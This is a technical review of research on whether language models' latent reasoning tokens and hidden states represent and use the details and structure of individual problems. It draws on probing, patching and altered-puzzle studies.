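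*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) found the same division. Replacing latent tokens with their average made little difference on two sets of logic puzzles, but on maths problems each additional token tended to raise the probability of the model's final answer.

The training data of visual models may explain why they ignore their latent tokens. The helper images in that data are mostly cut out of the original photo, so the model can find the same information in the photo itself. Viveiros and colleagues tested this by retraining LanteRn with the relevant part of each photo hidden. The retrained model scored 75% with the correct latent tokens and 59% to 61% with uninformative ones.

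LanteRn was also trained on puzzles about rotating Tetris-like shapes, where the helper image showed the rotation. It scored 86% with the correct latent tokens, 25% to 30% with uninformative ones, and only 33% with the tokens it generated itself. Guessing gives 25%. The model had learned to use information in latent tokens but not to generate tokens containing that information.

More detailed supervision during training can make a model depend more on its latent tokens. Cui and colleagues compared Coconut and CODI, whose training hardly constrains the individual latent tokens, with methods that match the tokens to the steps of a written solution. Without latent tokens, the accuracy of CoLaR, one of these methods, fell to almost 0% on maths problems, while CODI still solved about 30% in a small Llama model. CoLaR was also the only method that depended on its tokens in the logic puzzles. In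 *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, tokens from misleading inputs lowered CoLaR's accuracy from 27.33% to 1.00%, so the tokens' content matters as well as their presence.

Supervising the content is not always enough, though. RoT learns from images of written solutions, yet its tokens are interchangeable. Wei and colleagues also tested DLR, which picks its latent tokens from a fixed set. These tokens contained information about the question, since the researchers could recover intermediate reasoning from them, but the model didn't use it. Accuracy stayed between 51% and 53% whether they swapped, randomised or deleted the tokens, and fell to 1% when they kept the tokens but hid the question from the model at the answering stage.

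Wei and colleagues attribute both failures to giving the model the question while it learns to answer, since it can earn the reward for a correct answer without using the latent tokens. Their method, CALR, trains the tokens with a second model that has to recover the answer and the written solution without the question. On school maths problems, replacing CALR's tokens with those from another problem lowered its accuracy from 64.3% to 1.4%, even though it still had the right question. The researchers could decode 74% of the current problem's intermediate values from its tokens, compared with 7% of the values from other problems.

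## What this implies for claims that a model represents its problem

CALR needs latent tokens from the right problem. Whether it therefore represents that problem depends on what "represents" means. The puzzle "Ann is taller than Ben, and Ben is taller than Cara. Who is the tallest?" can serve as an example.

The weakest reading, the details claim, is that the hidden states carry the details of the question, so a probe could recover the three names and who is taller than whom. The structure claim is that relations between hidden states match relations in the problem. For example, the states at the three names might lie in order of height along some direction. The use claim is that the model also uses that order to find the answer. If so, moving Cara's state past Ann's along the same direction should make the model answer "Cara".

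The details claim can be true without the other two. A model could store both sentences more or less word for word and never arrange the three people by height. Clusters by task type support none of the three claims, since they show only that a state reflects the kind of question. Probes give some support to the details claim. For example, they can recover the six digits of a sum from Gemma's hidden state at the equals sign.

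### Why a match in structure is not enough

A map represents a town partly by sharing its structure, and some philosophers think brains represent things in a similar way. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies this idea to language models. A structural correspondence pairs internal states with outside things so that the relations among the states match the relations among the things. In some models, for instance, words for similar colours tend to have similar hidden states. Williams argues that such a match alone can't make the states represent colour, because structural correspondences are everywhere.

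Hidden states have so many dimensions that some direction will put almost any 1,000 of them in whatever order a researcher chooses. As with a probe, such a direction is meaningful only if it also orders new states correctly.

Even a match that holds for new states may not explain the model's behaviour. Williams points out that it could be a coincidence, or a by-product of another match that explains the behaviour better. For example, words for similar colours may occur in similar sentences, and the model's behaviour may depend only on the sentences. Similarly, hidden states could match the layout of a maths problem's text, and match the problem itself only because the text follows the problem's structure.

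Williams quotes three conditions from Lee and Calder for a structural match to explain a system's success. The system must perform some task, the outcome must depend on a part of the system that resembles the relevant things, and success must depend on how close the resemblance is. The standard example is the cells in a rat's brain that each respond to one place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, and according to several theories of navigation, the brain uses these links to find short routes. If so, distorting the links should lead to worse routes.

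Williams thinks a model trained only on text could represent something beyond text if it exploits a match in this way. The same conditions apply to a problem stated in a prompt.

### A grid that models form but hardly use

An experiment by Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, shows how a model's hidden states can match the structure of a problem without the model using that match. They assigned unrelated words to the squares of a grid and gave models a list of the words visited on a long random walk across it. The prompt never mentioned the grid, but each word in the list came from a square next to the previous word's square.

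In four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, the hidden states of the words came to reflect the grid. One measure was the correlation between two distances for each pair of words i and j:

‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖ and |xᵢ − xⱼ| + |yᵢ − yⱼ|

Here x and y are a word's coordinates on the grid. The correlation generally rose as the walk got longer.

The models then had to use the grid to apply a rule. The prompt gave examples of the rule, such as pairing each word with the word two squares below it, and asked for the partner of a new word. On a four-by-four grid, accuracy was only about 40%. When the rule was to move one square, naming a random neighbour would have been right 33% of the time. Some models exceeded 75% when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, so the rule itself wasn't the main difficulty. Lepori and colleagues call a representation "inert" if it plays no causal role in the model's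 response.

The states may have partly lost their grid structure when the models had to use it, since the states for the same words matched the grid less closely in the examples of the rule than in the walk. Williams also warns that the original match may have been a by-product. Neighbours on the grid are also neighbours in the text, so a model that learns which words follow each other could end up with grid-like states without treating the words as places.

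GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which write out long reasoning before they answer, did better when the words lay on a line. Their accuracy collapsed on grids, even though the two Gemini models applied the rule almost perfectly once the prompt described the grid.

### The sceptical argument and its prediction

Hidden states group strongly by type of question, which can prompt doubt about whether models represent individual problems. A model that recognises a familiar type can use a stock method or even a stock answer, and this is often right because benchmarks contain many familiar types. On this view, neither the clusters nor a high score shows that the model represents the particular problem.

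Hidden states that cluster by task are weak evidence that a model gives stock responses. The states for two questions can be close together and still easy to tell apart, and a state that contains only the task at one position doesn't rule out details of the question at another. But researchers can test for stock responses without looking at hidden states. If the model relies on them, and someone changes a well-known problem but keeps its appearance, the model should give the response that fits the original.

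Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, did this with 97 well-known puzzles, changing as little as possible to make each one trivial. One puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both take on the third colour, and they can never all become the same colour. The altered version has 15 purple chameleons, so each can meet a yellow one, which turns them all maroon.

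For 64 puzzles with short answers, the researchers also moved the trivial version to a new setting. The chameleons, for example, became football fans who switch teams. If a model fails only because the puzzle looks familiar, it should do better in the new setting.

| Model | Original, all 97 | Trivial, all 97 | Original, 64 | Trivial, 64 | Trivial in new setting, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 58% | 33% | 52% |
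| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | 73% | 75% | 80% |

Every model did worse on the 97 trivial puzzles than on the originals, which fits the prediction. About a fifth of o1's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to the trivial puzzles were wrong and nearly copied the solution to the original. All the models did better in the new setting, though o3 solved only about three more puzzles. Two of the tested models, o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, had drafted the new versions, which may have made the wording clearer as well as less familiar. No model came close to 100% in the new setting, so resemblance to a famous puzzle can't be the only cause of the errors.

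In *Phantom Recall*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) made 149 altered versions of 25 puzzles. As judged by human graders, accuracy on these ranged from 29.5% for GPT-4o to 59.7% for o3, while the models had almost no trouble with the original puzzles. But some of the alterations are open to dispute. In one, a dog crosses a river in heavy rain without getting its fur wet, and the model has to say whether the river is more likely to be frozen or the dog bald. A model could get this wrong even if it noticed the change.

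The newest models in these two studies came out in spring 2025. In the first study, o3 already had a much smaller gap than GPT-4o, so the rates are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

### Reversed problems and standard templates

*REVERSEMATH* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reverses existing maths problems. If the original asks for the sum of 17 and 25, the reversed version gives the total, 42, and asks for the number added to 17. A model that answers 42 has repeated the original answer.

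Across 20 open models, only 0.2% to 2.9% of answers repeated the original number, depending on the benchmark. The share rose to 5.7% in a cruder version that left the original question in the text and added a second one, so some of those models may have answered the original question by mistake. Even the low rates may overstate the role of memory, because a reversed problem always includes the original answer among its given numbers, and a model could copy it from the prompt.

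The rates were lowest for the most recent benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues see this as consistent with memorisation, since those problems are less likely to have been in the training data. But the benchmarks also differ in difficulty and kind of answer. Overall accuracy rose in some cases after the reversal and fell in others. On one set of competition problems, Gemma 3 12B's accuracy rose from 14.3% to 46.4%, so the reversed problems are sometimes easier.

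More recent models make a related mistake when they write programs. In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 write programs for 100 problems in areas such as scheduling and routing. They describe the three models as a snapshot from late 2025. In one setup, each program stated the problem's constraints in Python and left the search to existing software. They ran the programs on 4,577 instances and examined 750 results that broke the original rules.

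In 16% of these cases, the model had applied the template of a familiar problem. In one problem, a purchaser had to buy a list of goods and could skip unneeded markets, but the model treated it as a tour that has to visit every place. In another 38%, the program left out one or two constraints from a long description. These omissions may have nothing to do with templates, since a model can also lose track of a detail in an unfamiliar problem. The remaining cases came from confusion about the output format or about special values in the data.

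Template errors make up less than 1% of everything the three models' programs attempted in this setup, and missing constraints make up about 2%. There are even fewer separate misreadings, because one faulty program can fail on dozens of instances. The audit covered only one kind of wrong result, so these figures are not complete error rates. Still, they suggest that stock templates cause some failures in fairly recent models but don't explain most of what the models do.

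### Errors after the model has registered the change

A model's hidden states may reflect an alteration to a problem even when its answer fits the original. The altered prompt almost certainly produces a different state, and the model may even calculate with the new detail before it goes wrong.

The solution that o1 gave to the altered chameleon puzzle is a good example. The usual proof for the original puzzle follows the quantity

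S = P + 2Y

where P and Y are the numbers of purple and yellow chameleons. Meetings never change the remainder of S after division by 3. In the original puzzle, S starts at 13 + 30 = 43, which leaves a remainder of 1. If all 45 chameleons had one colour, the remainder would be 0, so this can't happen. In the altered version, S starts at 15 + 30 = 45, with a remainder of 0, and an all-maroon island also has a remainder of 0.

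o1 worked out the new remainder correctly and concluded that the chameleons could all turn maroon. This is the right answer, but the argument shows only that the proof of impossibility no longer works. The model had registered the change from 13 to 15 and used it in the calculation. It had taken the method from the original puzzle and missed the obvious solution of pairing off purple and yellow.

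Zhao and colleagues give an example of a model replacing a correct answer with the stock one. The model derived −1 for a reversed problem, wrote that a length can't be negative, and then gave 20, the answer to the original problem, using the equation "100-|-1|=20".

Models can sometimes make better use of the altered details when the prompt tells them to. When Mukhopadhyay and colleagues instructed five open models not to rely on outside knowledge or make assumptions, accuracy rose by 5 to 10 percentage points. The new prompts also gave instructions about the answer's format, which may account for part of the gain.

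These examples come from the models' written output, so they don't show what the hidden states contained at each point. A model can fail an altered puzzle because information about the change never reached the position where it chose its method, because it didn't use that information there, or because it later replaced a correct result with a familiar answer. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to probe the hidden states for the change at each point and then patch in states from the original puzzle.

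### Answers that the type alone could not produce

Correct answers to newly written problems are evidence that a model doesn't only recognise types of problem. A smaller, 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 correctly answered 96.5% of the reversed GSM8K problems that Zhao and colleagues generated, compared with 96.6% of the originals. A model that had memorised the originals could recall the missing numbers, but only by recognising the individual question.

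If a model's response depended only on the type of question, all questions of one type would get the same response. To correctly answer 50 new questions that all have different answers, such a model would have to put each question in its own type, which amounts to distinguishing individual questions.

The model may well solve many of these problems by recognising a familiar method and filling in the details, as people often do. A sceptic who raises this as an objection still accepts the details claim, since the model must have the details to fill them in, and disputes only the other two claims. The details must also be somewhere in the model's hidden states, because different answers require different states. We can't tell from the score where they are, or whether their arrangement matches the structure of the problem.

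### States taken from written reasoning

Patching can test what a state contributes to the answer. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) ran two models on 1,319 problems from GSM8K. With written reasoning (chain of thought), Llama-3.1-8B solved 84.6% and Qwen2.5-7B solved 89.2%. When answering directly, they solved only 8.7% and 19.8%. The researchers took the state at a single token of the written reasoning and inserted it at the final prompt position of the direct-answer run for the same problem.

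For more than 99% of the problems, at least one such patch led to the right answer. For Llama, this includes all but six of the roughly 200 problems on which its written reasoning had failed. The researchers conclude that the hidden states often contain what the model needs to solve the problem, even when its reasoning ends in a wrong answer.

But they tried patching every token of the reasoning at about half the layers, nearly 3,000 patches for a typical problem. If each patch had an independent 0.2% chance of success, at least one would succeed for 99.7% of the problems. The share of individual patches that worked is more informative. In Llama it was 18% to 33%, depending on the layer, well above the 8.7% without a patch.

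Some patches may have worked by making the model write out its reasoning. The patched run still contains the whole question, so the model could solve it from scratch. Llama got 62.5% right when a patch led to full written reasoning, and 10.8% when it led to a bare answer. Patching in states from the first quarter of the reasoning worked best, although most of the calculation comes later. With enough room to write, the model solved up to 80% of the problems after a patch from one early position and layer, close to what it achieves with ordinary written reasoning.

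As a control, Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the states in successful patches with random vectors of the same length. Only 20.7% of the patches still worked, so disturbing the model is usually not enough to make a patch succeed. States from another problem's reasoning would be a stricter control, because they could also prompt the model to write out its steps but wouldn't contain this problem's details.

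A second study addresses this partly, by comparing directions for single questions with an average for the task. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used 25 tasks, from arithmetic to film recommendations. For each question, they averaged the states whose patches had worked (c⁺) and those whose patches had failed (c⁻). They then turned the final prompt state of the direct-answer run to point along

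c⁺ − 0.5 c⁻

without changing its length.

| Condition | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 52% |
| Written reasoning | 69% | 77% |
| Direct answer, question's own direction | 85% | 86% |
| Direct answer, average direction for the task | 46% | 50% |
| Direct answer, question's failed states | 9% | 16% |

A general instruction to reason step by step should have survived the averaging, so it can't explain the whole gain. The result also shows that small differences between states can matter a lot. The successful averages for two questions of the same task had a cosine similarity of 0.83 in Llama and 0.90 in Qwen, yet averaging the directions over the task removed the entire benefit.

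The part specific to the question may be little more than its answer, though. On a yes/no task, if the right answer is "yes", the patches that work are the ones that make the model say "yes". Their average could point towards "yes" regardless of the question, and averaging over a task with both answers would cancel this out. This explanation is less convincing for arithmetic, where the answers are open-ended and the models wrote an average of 39 to 66 tokens. On one problem, Llama answered −40 directly and 80 after written reasoning, but with the question's own direction it wrote four short lines and reached the correct answer, 48.

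Mehrafarin and Konstas needed the correct answer to find each direction. When they trained a regression to predict the directions from the prompt's own state, accuracy stayed at the level of a direct answer. The directions therefore show what a state at this position can make the model do, but not that the model already had the information they contain when it finished reading the question.

### Actions under new names

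Reasoning models can also build up a representation of unfamiliar terms while they work. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, using QwQ-32B, an open model trained to write long reasoning. QwQ solved 96% of puzzles that involved rearranging four blocks using actions such as "pick up" and "stack". When unrelated words replaced the usual terms, so that "pick up" became "attack", it still solved 35%, whereas two versions of Qwen2.5-32B not trained to write long reasoning solved none.

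The researchers invented 14 further sets of names and tracked the hidden states at the action words. They subtracted the average over all actions to leave only what distinguishes one action from another. As the reasoning went on, the states for the same action under different names became more alike, until the similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens.

To test whether this helps the model, they blended the adapted vector v for each action into its state h early in the reasoning:

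h → ⅔ h + ⅓ v

They then restored the state's original length. Vectors averaged over all the sets of names raised accuracy the most. The gains were modest on average but reached 10 percentage points in some cases. In the first ten layers, even random vectors helped, perhaps by weakening the misleading everyday meanings of the words. From layer 20 on, the adapted vectors did better than random ones.

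Another test replaced the states at the action words with averaged vectors. Accuracy was higher when each action received its own vector than when the researchers shuffled the vectors among the actions. Since both versions inserted the same set of vectors, the benefit must come from matching each vector to the right action. This comes much closer to establishing the use claim than the grid experiment does.

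However, the vectors represent actions that occur in every puzzle, not the position of the blocks in a particular one. They show that the model uses an adapted representation of the puzzles' rules. This adaptation is not specific to reasoning models, because QwQ's base model developed similar states when it read the same reasoning.

In one set, the names were random strings, and QwQ recognised the original puzzle type and translated the terms back. It wrote about 2,000 tokens instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000. A model can therefore both recognise a familiar type of problem and work out the details, and in this case recognising the type made the working much shorter.

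### From the end of the prompt to the end of the reasoning

Anyone claiming that a model represents its problem also needs to specify when it does so. In *Reasoning as State Transition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared seven Qwen2.5-7B models at different stages of training. They trained probes to find the correct answer in the last-layer state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

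On the hardest multiple-choice logic puzzles, a probe on the pretrained model found the answer in 37.0% of cases. The same probe on a model with random weights reached 25.0%, so the pretrained model's state contained some information about the solution. Further training hardly increased this information. On puzzles of medium difficulty, it raised the accuracy of the models' written answers by up to 33.2 percentage points, but the probe's accuracy by only 1.6.

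Most of the improvement must therefore come from what happens after the prompt. On reasoning tasks, the hidden states changed continuously as the model wrote and ended up very different from the initial ones. On a factual control task, a probe could read the answer about equally well throughout. The correctness of the model's answer was closely related to the final state and only weakly to the initial one. In further tests, the meaning of the written steps accounted for most of the change, and extra computation alone did not improve the states.

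Studies that probe only the final prompt position may thus miss most of the representation that a model builds. But after long reasoning, the model has already written out intermediate results, and perhaps the answer, so a probe of its hidden state may succeed by picking up the solution from that text. Such a success would not show that the state preserves the structure of the problem.

### The evidence that each claim requires

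To support the claim that a model represents a question's details, a probe has to identify those details in wordings it did not see in training. The test should include nearly identical questions, such as 17 + 25 and 17 + 26, and a baseline that uses only the text. A probe's failure at one position does not refute the claim. For altered puzzles, the probe would have to detect the alteration at the point where the model chooses a method.

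To support the claim that a model represents a problem's structure, its hidden states must match that structure on new problems, in a way that wording can't explain. "Cara is shorter than Ben, and Ben is shorter than Ann" describes the same order of heights as the original puzzle but mentions the people in reverse. If the states at the names follow height in both versions, rather than the order of mention, they reflect the problem and not just the text. The puzzle study by Mondorf and colleagues used similar controls for appearance, but applied them to the type of action rather than the structure of a single puzzle.

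To support the use claim, researchers have to change the structure in the hidden states and predict the new answer in advance. Moving Cara past Ann should produce "Cara", and moving her only past Ben should leave the answer at "Ann" but change who is shortest. Random changes of the same size should not have these effects. Neither should inserting states from an unrelated question with the same answer, since a change that only inserts the answer would produce the same output as a change to the structure. Performance should also decline as the match gets worse, as Lee and Calder's third condition requires. Liang and Pan's swaps partly show how to run such a test, but they transferred only one intermediate result, in a small model trained for one kind of problem.
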